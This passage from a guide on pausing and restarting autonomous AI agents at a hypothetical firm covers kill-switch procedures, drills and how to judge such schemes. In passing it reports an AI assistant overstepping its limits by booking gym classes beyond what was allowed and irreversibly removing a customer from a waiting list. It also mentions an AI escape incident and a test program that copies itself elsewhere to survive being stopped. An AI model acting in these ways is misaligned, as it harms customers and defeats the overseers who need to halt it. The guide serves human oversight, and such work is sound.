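When the engineer presses pause, the software sends a prepared message to the second engineer, the finance duty manager and the chief operating officer, so that she doesn't have to call them while agents may still be active. The finance duty manager contacts the bank, and one named person tells affected customers and the regulator. Banks seem to find this part hard. In a survey of 230 American banking professionals that Duffus and May cite, about 72 percent named either kill-switch procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators as the area they felt least prepared for. Duffus and May work for Wolters Kluwer, which ran the survey and has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells compliance services.

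Outsiders may notice the trouble before Calder does. The NCSC encourages organisations to make it easy for others to see whose agent they are dealing with. A supplier or bank also needs a phone number for Calder that someone answers at night. An email to a general inbox can go unread for a day and a half, as OpenAI's warning to Services Australia did.

Stopping the agents doesn't undo what they have already done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, described an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. Before Calder restarts its agents, someone has to compare the payments they sent with those the bank received, restore the old bank details and look for scheduled work that is still active. If the agents restarted with an incomplete record,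 they might pay some invoices twice.

The engineer who ordered the pause takes no part in the decision to restart. Calder also promises in writing that nobody will lose pay or promotion for a stop made in good faith, even if the alarm was false. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any review should judge the decision rather than its outcome, by asking what evidence the person had and whether she was open about her uncertainty. They mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. An engineer whose employer counted false alarms against her could similarly improve her record by pausing less often.

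The same standard has to apply when someone decides not to stop the agents. If the engineer looks at the log and records why she thinks the alarm is false, but turns out to be wrong, her manager should ask whether her reasoning was sensible at the time. If the company punished only missed stops, its engineers would pause the agents at every alarm.

### Rehearsing the stop

Calder first tests each control on a copy of the system that sends pretend payments. Engineers pause the agents halfway through a batch and check whether anything is lost or paid twice. They then cut the network, the credentials and the link to the model one at a time, and look for anything still running. These tests should come before any drill on the live system, because the first one may well break something.

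The live drill starts with an unannounced page on a quiet night. The engineer pauses the real agents, and the finance duty manager carries out a review, then restarts them with the second engineer. An observer records the time of each step. In some drills the observer tells the engineer not to answer, to find out whether the deputy does. *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, recommends training people for their own roles with AI scenarios they might face. For the finance duty manager, that would mean practising with a forged letter about a change of bank rather than hearing a general talk about cyberattacks.

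The NCSC also suggests running autonomous agents during office hours at first, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends only once the controls have been shown to work. For the first month, Calder could have its agents make payments only in the afternoon.

A successful drill is only weak evidence that a stop works reliably. If a stop failed one time in ten, ten drills in a row would still all succeed 35 percent of the time. Calder would need 29 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in ten, which would take almost two and a half years of monthly drills. The parts that are easy to test, such as the pager and the login, are worth testing every week.

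Staff also behave differently in a drill. Fear of costing the company money is one of the main reasons people hesitate in a real emergency, and an engineer who suspects that the alarm is a test has no reason to feel it. A drill can therefore test whether she knows how to pause the agents, but not whether she would be willing to when the alarm is real.

These tests also mostly use agents that don't resist being stopped. Calder could write a simple program that restarts itself on another machine whenever someone stops it, and see whether staff find the second copy. This would still only test staff against a trick that someone at Calder has thought of.

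### Judging a scheme that already exists

Someone who has to judge another organisation's scheme can start by asking who is able to stop the system. Rosenbacke and colleagues require four things of the answer:

- a named person with defined authority, not a committee or a job title
- the date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect
- a number that someone else can measure, such as how many decisions people challenged or how long the checks took
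- a stop that someone has used, or has tested while an independent observer watched, or an honest statement that neither has happened

If Calder replied that its AI governance committee had robust processes for halting agents where appropriate, that answer would fail on all four. It would pass if it replied that Nadia Cole has been responsible for the pause procedure since 1 September, that engineers have paused the agents nine times since then, typically in five minutes, and that its auditor watched a full test on 14 October in which the network cut failed. Disclosing the failed test makes the answer more believable.

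OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms would only partly pass. OpenAI published it on a known date, and the escape of 20 September was a real test of something like it, though the test went badly. But OpenAI has not named the people who decide. Thirty minutes is also only a limit, so an outsider would want to know how many alarms there had been and how often staff had met the limit.

The number of stops is the easiest of the four to misread, because few stops could mean that the agents behave well or that nobody dares to stop them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. That works well for decisions to train or release a model, where people can argue beforehand, but the share of triggers that led to a pause is more useful for a night shift.

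A scheme can give all four answers and still not work. These signs suggest that it exists mainly on paper:

- The holder's account doesn't work, or the holder has left. Ask her to log in while you watch.
- The triggers never occur. Run them against last year's records. If Calder's limit on bank changes had been a thousand an hour, its engineers would never have received a page.
- The contract with a supplier doesn't mention stopping the system.
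- Nobody can explain how the work would get done without the system.
- Staff record objections only after the decision, when they can no longer change it.
- Important steps depend on phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".
- The company has weakened the scheme without giving reasons. Stelling and colleagues note that if a framework has no log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a lower standard.

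The first check takes two minutes and is probably the best place to start.

### The limits of naming one person

Naming one person prevents everyone from assuming that somebody else will act, but that person can fall ill, sleep through a page or resign. A deputy helps less if the same failure can stop both people from responding. If two engineers each miss one page in five for unrelated reasons, 4 percent of pages will go unanswered. But if their phones use the same network and it fails, neither engineer will receive the page. Calder should put the phones on different networks and update the rota on the day someone leaves.

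A named person is also an easier target. A fraudster who knows which engineer is on call can impersonate her, threaten her or keep her phone busy. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each decision to have a publicly identified owner. That is reasonable for the executive who answers for the scheme, but it should be enough for colleagues and an outside auditor to know the names of the engineers on the rota.

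The company may also blame the named person for everything. Suppose Calder's engineer misses the page at 1:00 and the automatic pause fails too. She made a mistake, but other people let the agents change bank details, chose the monitoring software and decided how many engineers to employ at night. That is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want the record to include the wider chain of decisions. A senior executive should therefore own Calder's table, sign it, pay for the second engineer and be required to explain why a control didn't work.
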